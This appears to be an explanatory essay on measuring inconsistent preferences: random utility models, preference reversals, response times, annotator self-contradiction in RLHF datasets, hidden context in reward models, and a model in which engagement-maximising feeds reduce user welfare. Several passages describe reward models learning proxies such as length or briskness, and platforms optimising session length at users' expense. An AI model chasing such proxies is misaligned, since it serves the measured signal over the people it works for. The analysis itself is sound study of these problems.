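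Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices would hide this pattern. Each option wins as often as it loses, so the model would give all three the same score and predict an even split for every pair, when the true split is two to one. An assistant that followed the majorities instead could keep replacing its offer forever, because for each kind of help, the student prefers another on most evenings. If it could recognise the student's mood, it would offer the best option for that evening.

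The circle violates strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a person who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. The condition always holds when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap means a higher probability. For example, if the student chooses A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, each gap is ln 3. The gap between A and C is then 2 × ln 3, and the logistic formula predicts that the student will choose A over C 90% of the time, compared with 91% in Thurstone's model.

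Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that all random utility models satisfy this condition. That is true of the models they define, which have independent and identically distributed noise. But economists often use the term more broadly, to include any probability distribution over rankings, such as the three moods, and not all of these models satisfy the condition.

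Independent noise alone doesn't guarantee strong stochastic transitivity either. Suppose A, B and C have fixed values of 2, 1 and 0, and A's value varies a lot from evening to evening (a standard deviation of 3) while the other two barely vary (0.5 each). With normal noise, the person chooses B over C 92% of the time but A over C only 74% of the time. The choices don't form a circle, since A still beats B and C more often than not, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as B does.

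Chawla and colleagues used the condition to test seven language models. When asked repeatedly whom a runaway car should hit, one model usually picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but picked the old woman over the athlete. Violations across the four tasks were too large for independent, identical noise around one ranking to explain. A mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ranking and probability of applying, often predicted the answers better. The same method could in principle recover a student's moods, but it needs many comparisons. In this study, every language model answered every pair several times under each of eight conditions.

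### Could noise alone cause preference reversals?

In a standard preference reversal, someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. A random utility model will produce some reversals even if the person has one fixed set of values, because noise can affect the choice, the price or both. But if the noise is symmetric, the person should choose the bet with the higher fixed value more than half the time, and also price it higher more than half the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose the safer bet three times and priced the long shot higher three times, which doesn't fit this pattern well.

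Noise alone, without any bias, can produce a lopsided pattern of reversal rates, opposite to the one Lichtenstein and Slovic found. Suppose a cautious person chooses the safer bet 75% of the time and, independently, prices it higher 75% of the time. They will price the long shot higher in only 25% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, but will price the safer bet higher in 75% of the cases where they chose the long shot.

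Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2020), in *Stochastic choice and preference reversals*, built a fuller model of this kind. They found that random choice and risk aversion are enough to explain the opposite reversals, which are frequent in some experiments designed to eliminate the standard ones. They needed to add a bias in how people price long shots to explain the standard reversals. They estimated people's values from separate choices, compared these with the stated prices, and put the overpricing of long shots at 293%. A later version of the paper, with five experiments, again found the pricing bias only for long shots.

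An earlier study, *Preference reversals* (2016), had reached a similar conclusion from how long people took to choose. Choices that ended in a reversal took longer than others, as expected if the two bets were close in value and noise determined the choice. Noise could explain why reversals occur, but overpricing was needed to explain why one kind is so much more common than the other.

The way people state a value also affects how often preference reversals occur. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people valued a bet by naming an equally good probability of winning than when they named an equally good sum of money. Noise in people's choices would not explain this difference alone. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* reports that people are quite regular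 within choice tasks and within valuation tasks, but that the two seem to involve very different thought processes.

Randomness alone can still produce the standard pattern. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, considers people who draw a ranking at random from a set each time they decide, as the student with three moods does. Some sets of rankings predict the lopsided reversals, but Braga finds those sets hard to justify. A modeller with enough freedom in choosing the noise can fit almost anything, so the fit is weak evidence that noise causes the reversals.

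### What response times add

People tend to answer faster when one option is much better than the other. An observer who knows how long a choice took can therefore learn something about how large the difference was at that moment, which the choice alone doesn't show. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use response times to recover a preference without assuming that the noise is symmetric.

Suppose an app records how long the student takes to pick hints or the solution each evening. Let F(hints, t) be the share of the hints requests that the student makes within t seconds, and F(solution, t) the share of the solution requests. The odds of hints are 3 to 1, so the test is whether

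F(solution, t) ≤ 3 × F(hints, t) for every t

In other words, the number of solution requests made by any cut-off time should not exceed the number of hints requests made by then. If this holds, the average value of hints is at least as high as that of the solution, whatever the shape of the noise.

If the student takes two seconds to ask for hints and ten to ask for the solution, the condition holds. The slow solution requests suggest evenings when the two were nearly tied, so they can't outweigh the fifteen evenings of hints. If these times are reversed, the condition fails, because after two seconds the student has made all five solution requests and no hint requests. We would expect this pattern from the student who mildly favours hints on most evenings and badly wants the solution on a few. In that case, the data don't settle which is worth more on average.

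The method has little downside if the usual assumptions are true. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that the test will identify the correct preference in data from any random utility model with symmetric noise, provided that larger gaps in utility produce faster answers. They also suggest that response times might sometimes show which of two ways of framing a question brings people's choices closer to their underlying preferences.

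If the modeller does assume symmetric noise, they can also use response times to infer a preference between two options the person has never compared. If the student quickly picks hints over a video lecture but hesitates before picking a worked example over the same lecture, they probably value hints further above the lecture, and so prefer hints to the worked example. Transitivity alone wouldn't show this, because the student prefers both to the lecture. Comparing average times isn't reliable, so the modeller compares percentiles of the response times, with the percentiles determined by how often the person chose each option.

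Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested a method that uses response times to infer preferences. They applied it to two existing sets of choices between lotteries, one with 60 people making 960 choices each and the other with 30 people making 200 each. They inferred each person's ranking from choices involving one reference lottery, then predicted choices between the others. The method predicted 76% of these choices correctly in the first set and 72% in the second, while four standard models that ignore response times reached at most 60% and 59%. In an earlier test with snacks, the method predicted 81% of choices correctly.

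The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tried to predict how often a person would choose each lottery, which required them to assume that the noise has the same shape for every pair. At least one standard model then did better in each dataset, though not the same one. Accuracy also varied widely between people, ranging in the larger dataset from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

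Response times can also help distinguish circular preferences from noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) applied a related method to two datasets and concluded that a substantial share of the circles in people's choices were genuine, meaning that no model of noisy choices around a consistent ranking could explain them. Some people may therefore have no single ranking to estimate, like the student with three moods.

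Machine learning researchers have also started to use response times. Many rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that a larger difference in value makes the evidence build up faster, so the person answers sooner. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the model reduces to Bradley-Terry if one ignores the response times.

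Response times help most when a preference is strong. If two options differ in value by 3 noise units, the logistic formula predicts that a person will choose the better one 95% of the time, and if they differ by 6, 99.8% of the time. Because people rarely choose the worse option in either case, it takes many observations to tell the two gaps apart from choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that, for a simple class of reward models, the error grows exponentially with the size of the values when the model learns from choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response times.

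Response times are much noisier in a chat assistant than in a laboratory, because the delay before a student's next message includes time spent reading, typing and looking at another screen. A fast answer can also come from impulse, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer acknowledge. If the student asks for the solution within a second of opening the app at eleven at night, the method counts that as a strong preference, even if it is a habit the student is trying to break.

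## How does training on human feedback treat people who contradict themselves?

Developers who train assistants on human feedback usually ask each person to make a given choice only once, so they can't estimate how often that person would choose, for example, hints over a full solution.

### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a company asks an annotator to compare a hint and a full solution as responses to a homework request. Many projects require annotators to choose even when they have no preference. The company stores the request, the two responses and the annotator's choice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses.

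The company then filters the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal details, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because a response was incomplete, the annotator had failed an attention check, or something else looked abnormal. Filters like these remove people who aren't reading, but they can't detect a careful annotator who would pick the other response on another day.

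The remaining comparisons train the reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Write d for the score of the response the annotator picked minus the score of the other one. Training adjusts the scores to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible across all comparisons:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−d))

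The loss is 0.13 if the picked response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

If one annotator judged the same pair four times and picked the hint three times, the total loss would be smallest with the hint 1.10 points ahead, the same gap as for the student who chose hints on fifteen evenings out of twenty. If they picked each response twice, the loss would be smallest with a gap of zero. Contradictions between repeated judgments would therefore shrink the gap in the reward model.

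When a pair is judged only once, its loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two scores grows. Other data mostly limits that gap, because the reward model gives similar scores to similar responses, and some annotators chose the solution in other comparisons of a hint with a solution. One annotator's inconsistency is therefore mixed with disagreement between people, misclicks and any habit of favouring the response on the left. The formula treats all of these as random variation around one underlying score. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people violate this assumption, because they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and because different annotators want different things.

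### Why agreement between annotators says little

Early papers on RLHF reported agreement rates between different people. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported 73% agreement among the annotators who produced its training data and 77% among a separate group. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers.

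Two very different groups of annotators could produce the 73%. Imagine a group in which everyone is perfectly consistent, but for each pair 84% of people always prefer one response and 16% always prefer the other. Two random members agree if they are both in the majority or both in the minority, which has probability

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

In another hypothetical group, everyone has the same preference but picks the response they prefer only 84% of the time. Two members again agree 73% of the time. But an annotator who judged the same pair twice would repeat their choice only 73% of the time, compared with 100% in the group of consistent people.

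If annotators agree with one another 73% of the time, they may agree with their own earlier choices anywhere from 73% to 100% of the time, provided that conditions stay the same. Self-agreement can be lower if conditions change. For example, if all the annotators see the responses in the same order and lean towards the one on the left, they will agree with one another but contradict themselves when someone swaps the order.

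Measuring one annotator's consistency requires asking the same question again, which a few researchers have done. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had called a response "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better".

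People also switch more between lotteries that are close in value, so this difference is plausible, but with ten people it could be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may be to that answer rather than to the opposite preference.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise reports that qualified evaluators were often inconsistent, and sometimes circular, when they compared complex, high-quality responses. People can be much more consistent when a question depends less on their preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point.

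### Ratings from people with no opinion

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question barely correlated when they were asked it at different times. He concluded that they had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that non-attitudes also appear in the data used to train AI assistants. In their view, developers have worked hard on how to combine annotators' preferences but haven't checked whether those preferences exist.

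They also look for constructed preferences, which people form when asked, based on whatever stands out at that moment. Someone rating a cautious answer to a political question may see it as balanced one day and evasive the next. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information, because the person does care whether an answer is balanced or evasive.

Testing for either requires people who rated the same thing twice, which ordinary RLHF datasets rarely contain. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that come close. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful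 each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, then compared the two scores each person gave. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Neither percentage reliably measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies as well as matching prompts. In the rest, the person may simply have thought one reply was better. An appendix to the paper also reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, which doesn't match the 136 of 683.

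### The 44 identical items

Ghafouri and colleagues got cleaner evidence by narrowing the 136 pairs to 44 in which the same person had rated the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers then sorted the 44 cases into four kinds by judging, among other things, what the exchange was about, how good the reply was, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

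| Kind of answer | Example | One person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The model stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact (the person misread or misunderstood the task) | The model repeats the user's words back | 47 and 1 | 4 |
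| Genuine but unsettled preference | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

The scores in the "Hello" case cover almost the whole scale, even though the reply gives people little to disagree about. In another case, someone gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a hidden container that hobbyists search for).

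The 57% figure for non-attitudes applies only to the 44 inconsistent cases, which were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' ratings overall.

The result also partly follows from how the cases were sorted. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight on factual questions and none of the other 18. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they had classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about that kind of content, so we would expect a strong link between content and classification.

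An identical exchange can also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a good opening but a poor reply to someone who writes "Hello" because the model has stopped making sense. After the opening turn, Kirk and colleagues showed people two replies from the same model at once. In some of the 44 pairs, the person may therefore have seen the identical replies side by side rather than on separate occasions, and perhaps assumed that there had to be a difference.

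### Same request, different wording

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts with similar meanings. There were only seven such pairs, each rated by up to 100 people, for a total of 673 observations. Even a very precise result would describe these seven pairs rather than harm ratings in general.

In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, one pair has a question about how a school records and shares grades and a question about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People rated the second question 23 points more harmful on average, which seems reasonable, yet a gap of that size counts towards the 240 inconsistencies.

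A stricter analysis in the same paper avoids this problem. For the four unequal pairs, it counts only people who rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which gives 31 cases out of 392 (8%). For the three pairs that make the same request in different words, it counts only gaps of more than 30 points, which gives 47 out of 281 (17%). The total is 78 cases, or 12% of observations, instead of 36%.

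In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to one request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. But whether two prompts are the same request is partly a matter of opinion. In another of the three pairs, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but one adds "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps", so an annotator could reasonably see a difference in risk.

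### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency isn't only random, which makes it matter more. They split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65.

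This finding depends on how the researchers measured consistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. Then they divided that by how much the person's ratings varied across random sets of prompts, and counted a low ratio as consistent. The measure did not involve repeated questions.

Someone who rates every prompt near 100 automatically looks consistent because their ratings barely vary. Dividing by the person's own variation across random sets corrects for this, since their ratings vary just as little there and the ratio comes out near 1. The correction doesn't help with someone who rates everything in the harmful themes near 100 and gives low scores elsewhere.

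Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about computer crime, ranging from a mild question to a dangerous request. One gives scores of 95, 97, 100, 98 and 96, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If their ratings elsewhere are similar, the method labels the first annotator consistent and the second inconsistent, even though the second might give the same scores next week. This problem is serious in PluriHarms because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm. The 13-point difference may therefore show that strict annotators vary less within a theme, which is little evidence of whether lenient annotators contradict themselves.

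Ghafouri and colleagues found that keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt, recorded whether most of them rated it above 50, and compared the results with draws from all annotators. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts. The paper's best-known figure, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of verdicts, appears to add the two groups together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

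Some verdicts would change even if the annotators had been split at random, because five people are a small sample and 64% of the prompts come from the middle of the harm scale. We would need to know how many more verdicts change when the annotators are split by consistency than when they are split at random. If the consistency measure mostly selects strict annotators, filtering by it also removes people with a more permissive view of harm, who might hold that view steadily.

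### Would better statistics be enough?

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statisticians already know how to model noisy annotators, for example by giving each annotator and each item its own error rate. They reply that a single noise model doesn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude but can still learn from a constructed preference by keeping the wording fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks one response in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be reasonable.

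The Bradley-Terry formula handles the simplest non-attitudes fairly well. If annotators with no opinion pick at random between two equally good greetings, the greetings' fitted scores will be close to equal, which is about right. But if people without an opinion fall back on some cue, such as which response is longer, their choices look like a real preference for length, and the reward model learns to favor longer responses.

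Another objection is that errors average out over many judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that wording may push most people the same way. Their results for three reworded pairs support both sides. For the reactor prompts, 91 people gave one version an average of 80 and the other 65, so averaging did not remove the difference. For the prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people moved by more than 30 points, but shifts across the group nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

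A simpler explanation is that annotators get bored and stop paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, but they give no figures. They also point out that inconsistency varies with the wording and the type of content. That is some evidence against boredom, but bored annotators would probably also be more careless with a greeting than with a question about slavery.

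### When moods are hidden from the model

Even an attentive annotator with strong opinions can give a reward model misleading data if their judgment depends on something that isn't in the model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It can include who the annotator is, what instructions they received or what day of the week it is. A single annotator's mood also fits the definition.

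Suppose someone often asks an assistant for comments on their writing. Reply A is brisk and reply B is gentle. In 70% of moments, the person finds A better by 1 unit. In the other 30%, when they are already discouraged, A is worse by 10. The average difference in value is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3

so A is worth 2.3 units less than B on average. But A wins 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score for A that is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, higher than the score for B. An assistant trained on that score will learn to be brisk.

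More comparisons won't correct the mistake. The record would look the same if A were worse by only 0.1 in the discouraged moments, because an annotator who picks B doesn't say how much better it is. Numerical ratings can avoid the problem. If the person always rates B at 10, and rates A at 0 when discouraged and 11 otherwise, A averages 7.7, below B's 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to such ratings by least-squares regression recovers the average value of each response even when the context is hidden.

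They also prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula instead ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it wins against the others. This is the winning percentage when there are only two responses, but when there are more, the ranking of any two also depends on which others are in the dataset.

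Suppose a student is fresh 60% of the time and tired 40% of the time. When fresh, they rank hints first, the full solution second and a worked example third. When tired, they rank the solution first, the worked example second and hints third. The chances of each option winning each comparison are as follows.

| | Against hints | Against the solution | Against the worked example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
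| Hints | – | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| Full solution | 40% | – | 100% | 140% |
| Worked example | 40% | 0% | – | 40% |

The student chooses hints over each alternative 60% of the time. But the solution wins the most comparisons overall, because it always beats the worked example, so the reward model scores it highest. The model predicts that the student will choose hints over the solution 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If the company had left the worked example out of the data, the model would have ranked hints first.

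A fitted reward estimates how often annotators would choose a response over the others in the data, averaged over the people and moments the company sampled. It matches a stable preference if each person has one and all the variation around it is the symmetric noise that the formula assumes. Otherwise, a response can get a high reward by being slightly better most of the time, no matter how bad it is the rest of the time.

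### What developers could collect instead

The most direct remedy is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, so that everyone judges 15 to 20 items twice. In a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

That gives only a rough idea of each person's consistency. With 20 repeats, an annotator who agrees with themselves 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. More thorough checks cost much more. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that having human experts judge 15 pairs of responses, in both orders, for each of 650 questions would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

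Developers can also let people say that they have no preference, whereas a forced choice always records a winner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators called the two responses "about the same" in 148 (18%) of the 821 judgments left after filtering.

The same study dropped the ties and the "slightly better" judgments, leaving 291 strong preferences. After training on these, a model predicted people's choices 73% of the time, compared with about 59% for existing reward models. But the test also used only strong preferences, and the new model differed from the others in several ways, so we can't tell whether dropping weak preferences helped. The test also measured how well a model predicts choices, not whether an assistant trained with it gives better answers.

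Another option is to keep every comparison but trust some annotators more than others. A developer can multiply the gap between two scores by a number b for each annotator:

P(picks the higher-scoring response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × gap))

When two responses' scores differ by 1, an annotator with b = 2 picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and an annotator with b = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Training then gives less weight to the second annotator's choices.

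Without repeated items, however, the developer has to estimate b from how often an annotator's choices match the scores, which come mostly from other people. Someone with steady but unusual tastes therefore gets a low b and loses influence. Repeated items would distinguish this person from an inconsistent annotator, because the person with unusual tastes gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting annotators by measured consistency for this reason, but they say whether filtering or weighting improves the reward model is still an open question.

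Siththaranjan and colleagues change the reward model so that it predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects people's judgments. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and the method detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions. When they gave more weight to the low end of each range, the reward model was much less likely to favour responses that complied with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. This improves the reward model, but the hidden context in the test was a difference in instructions between annotators. A wide range also can't show how much worse a response is in bad moments if the data record only which response people preferred.

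### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum want annotators to report how strongly they prefer one response to another. They prove that a training method that learns only which response won each comparison cannot always find the assistant a developer would like best. In their proof, one assistant gives better answers to a medical question and another writes better poems. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Any such method will therefore give them the same assistant, which is wrong for one of them.

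To measure how strong a preference was, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators did this for over 25,000 pairs and said each pair took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. After adjusting for how high each annotator's values tended to be, replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures was worth 6.34, while replacing a casual explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13. If the person who asks for comments on their writing said how much they would pay in every mood, the average would correctly favour the gentle reply.

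Whitfill and Slocum compared training on these sums with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Test | Choices only (DPO) | With strength |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the option annotators prefer overall, in a simplified test with three prompts | 83% | 90% |
| Favours the preferred response in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
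| The same, giving more weight to pairs with larger sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, counting only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The simplified test adjusted a single number that mixed two sets of answers, so it isn't evidence about training a full assistant. The other four rows come from a trained language model. Its overall accuracy barely changed, and at 51% it was close to guessing. It did better on the pairs annotators cared about most and worse on style, which is what the method is meant to achieve. On Arena-Hard, it won about two more prompts per hundred but still lost nearly all of them.

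In a separate experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the human annotators with an existing reward model and used its scores as the true values. Training on the size of the differences between scores produced an average reward 50% higher than DPO did. The scores contained no human inconsistency, so the result shows how much strength ratings could help if people gave them perfectly.

The sums annotators named for chatbot responses were hypothetical, since nobody had to pay. Annotators could also choose one response and put a higher price on the other, as students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment did with bets. Even with prices, annotators would need to be asked more than once. Someone may prefer brisk comments on their writing on good days but not on bad ones. If they name a price only on a good day, the data will still favour the brisk reply.

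## How can giving people what they choose leave them worse off?

Measuring choices more accurately doesn't help if people choose things they don't want overall. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host deciding whether to refill the bowl can't tell from how much the guest ate whether the guest loves chips and wants more, or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

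Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. They leave out profit, although critics of social media often blame advertising for making it profitable to keep people online. The platform can't observe how well off its users are, but it can observe how long they stay, so it assumes that people stay longer when they are getting more out of it.

### A session in two parts

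In the model, a person scrolls through a feed one item at a time, and two decision-makers share control. System 2 is forward-looking and knows what the person wants from the visit. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow the names from psychology but use them loosely, for any conflict between impulse and plan. Four numbers describe the situation:

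- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants content.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another. Otherwise it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes, such as sleeping.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. The person then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

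A session therefore has a useful part and an overrun. The useful part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Once system 2 is done, the person leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to system 1. If the last useful item already fails to appeal, there is no overrun. On average the overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs the person W. Adding the two parts gives

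welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates that the person will stay on longer than intended, so they stay away if they expect opening it to leave them worse off.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8. The useful part then lasts five items and is worth 2.5. The table shows what happens as the platform switches to increasingly moreish content and nothing else changes.

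| Moreishness (p) | Average overrun | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | The person stays away | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness (p) rises from 0.5 to 0.7, sessions get 22% longer while welfare falls by almost 90%. At about p = 0.714, the overrun cancels the benefit of the useful part. At p = 0.75, a session would last eight items and leave the person 0.5 units worse off than not visiting, so they quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero welfare. A platform that kept adjusting its feed to lengthen sessions would see them grow steadily until its most engaged user went "cold turkey" and deleted the app.

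Quitting protects the person only if they foresee the overrun. Someone who thinks p is 0.6 when it is 0.75 expects each visit to be worth 1.0 but loses 0.5, and may open the app again the next evening.

### When longer sessions are good news

Longer sessions can also mean that people are better off. Suppose p is 0 and the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.83. The average session grows from five items to six, and welfare rises from 2.5 to 3. If p rises from 0 to 0.5 instead, the platform records the same increase in session length, but welfare falls to 1.5.

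Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. If enjoyment (v) rises with moreishness (p), so that v = 1.5 + p, welfare climbs from 2.5 at p = 0 to about 4.0 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.87. Session length grows throughout, from five items to about twelve. At the welfare peak, the person watches about 1.2 items more than they meant to, so eliminating unwanted viewing would lower welfare in this case.

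Sessions can be too long even without impulse. For example, a series of repair videos with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 would take ten items to deliver a welfare of 2, while a tighter series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 would deliver 2.5 in five items. According to a theorem in the paper, whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds people for longer with less valuable items. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

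A platform can't measure p, q or v directly, so it needs evidence from outside the session to tell which situation it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards how they feel about the time they spent, or how long they had wanted to stay. The platform can also count visits. At p = 0.75, a person whose alternative is worth 0.9 rather than 1 still gains 0.3 from a visit and keeps coming. The average session among remaining users would then be longer than before, but there would be fewer users.

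Another test for moreish content is to suggest a break. People who still want the content will carry on, while those who have stayed longer than they wanted get a chance to leave. If many people leave at the break, that suggests the content is moreish. This works only if the break returns control to system 2, and some people might leave because the interruption annoyed them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that such inferences can't come from data alone and depend on the designer's understanding of what a feature does.

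Offering more choice doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If each recommended video has a 30% chance of appealing to system 1, showing five videos instead of one raises the chance of an impulsive click from 30% to 83%. System 2 also gets a better selection, so the person can end up better or worse off overall. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly argues that people could ignore an extra option if it didn't tempt them, but a tempting one can draw them away from something better.

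These results count only system 2's gains and losses as welfare, which is open to dispute. Suppose each item in the overrun also gives 1.2 units of pleasure that system 2 disregards. If that pleasure counts, an extra item brings a net gain of 0.2 instead of a loss of 1, and the session at p = 0.7 is better than the one at p = 0.5. The person would behave the same either way, so choices alone can't show whether the pleasure counts. Likewise, the choices of the student who plans on hints every Sunday and asks for the solution every Thursday can't show which preference to count. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they are choosing the long-run side. Brain data can't show which side to count either, according to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025).

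Asking people to pick a system in advance doesn't settle whether it should serve their stable preferences or their momentary choices. *Recommendation and Temptation* suggests offering new users a choice between a recommender that resists temptation and one that maximises engagement. It predicts that they would always choose the first, because the "self" making this choice is the one whose goals that recommender serves.

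### Can people steer the algorithm themselves?

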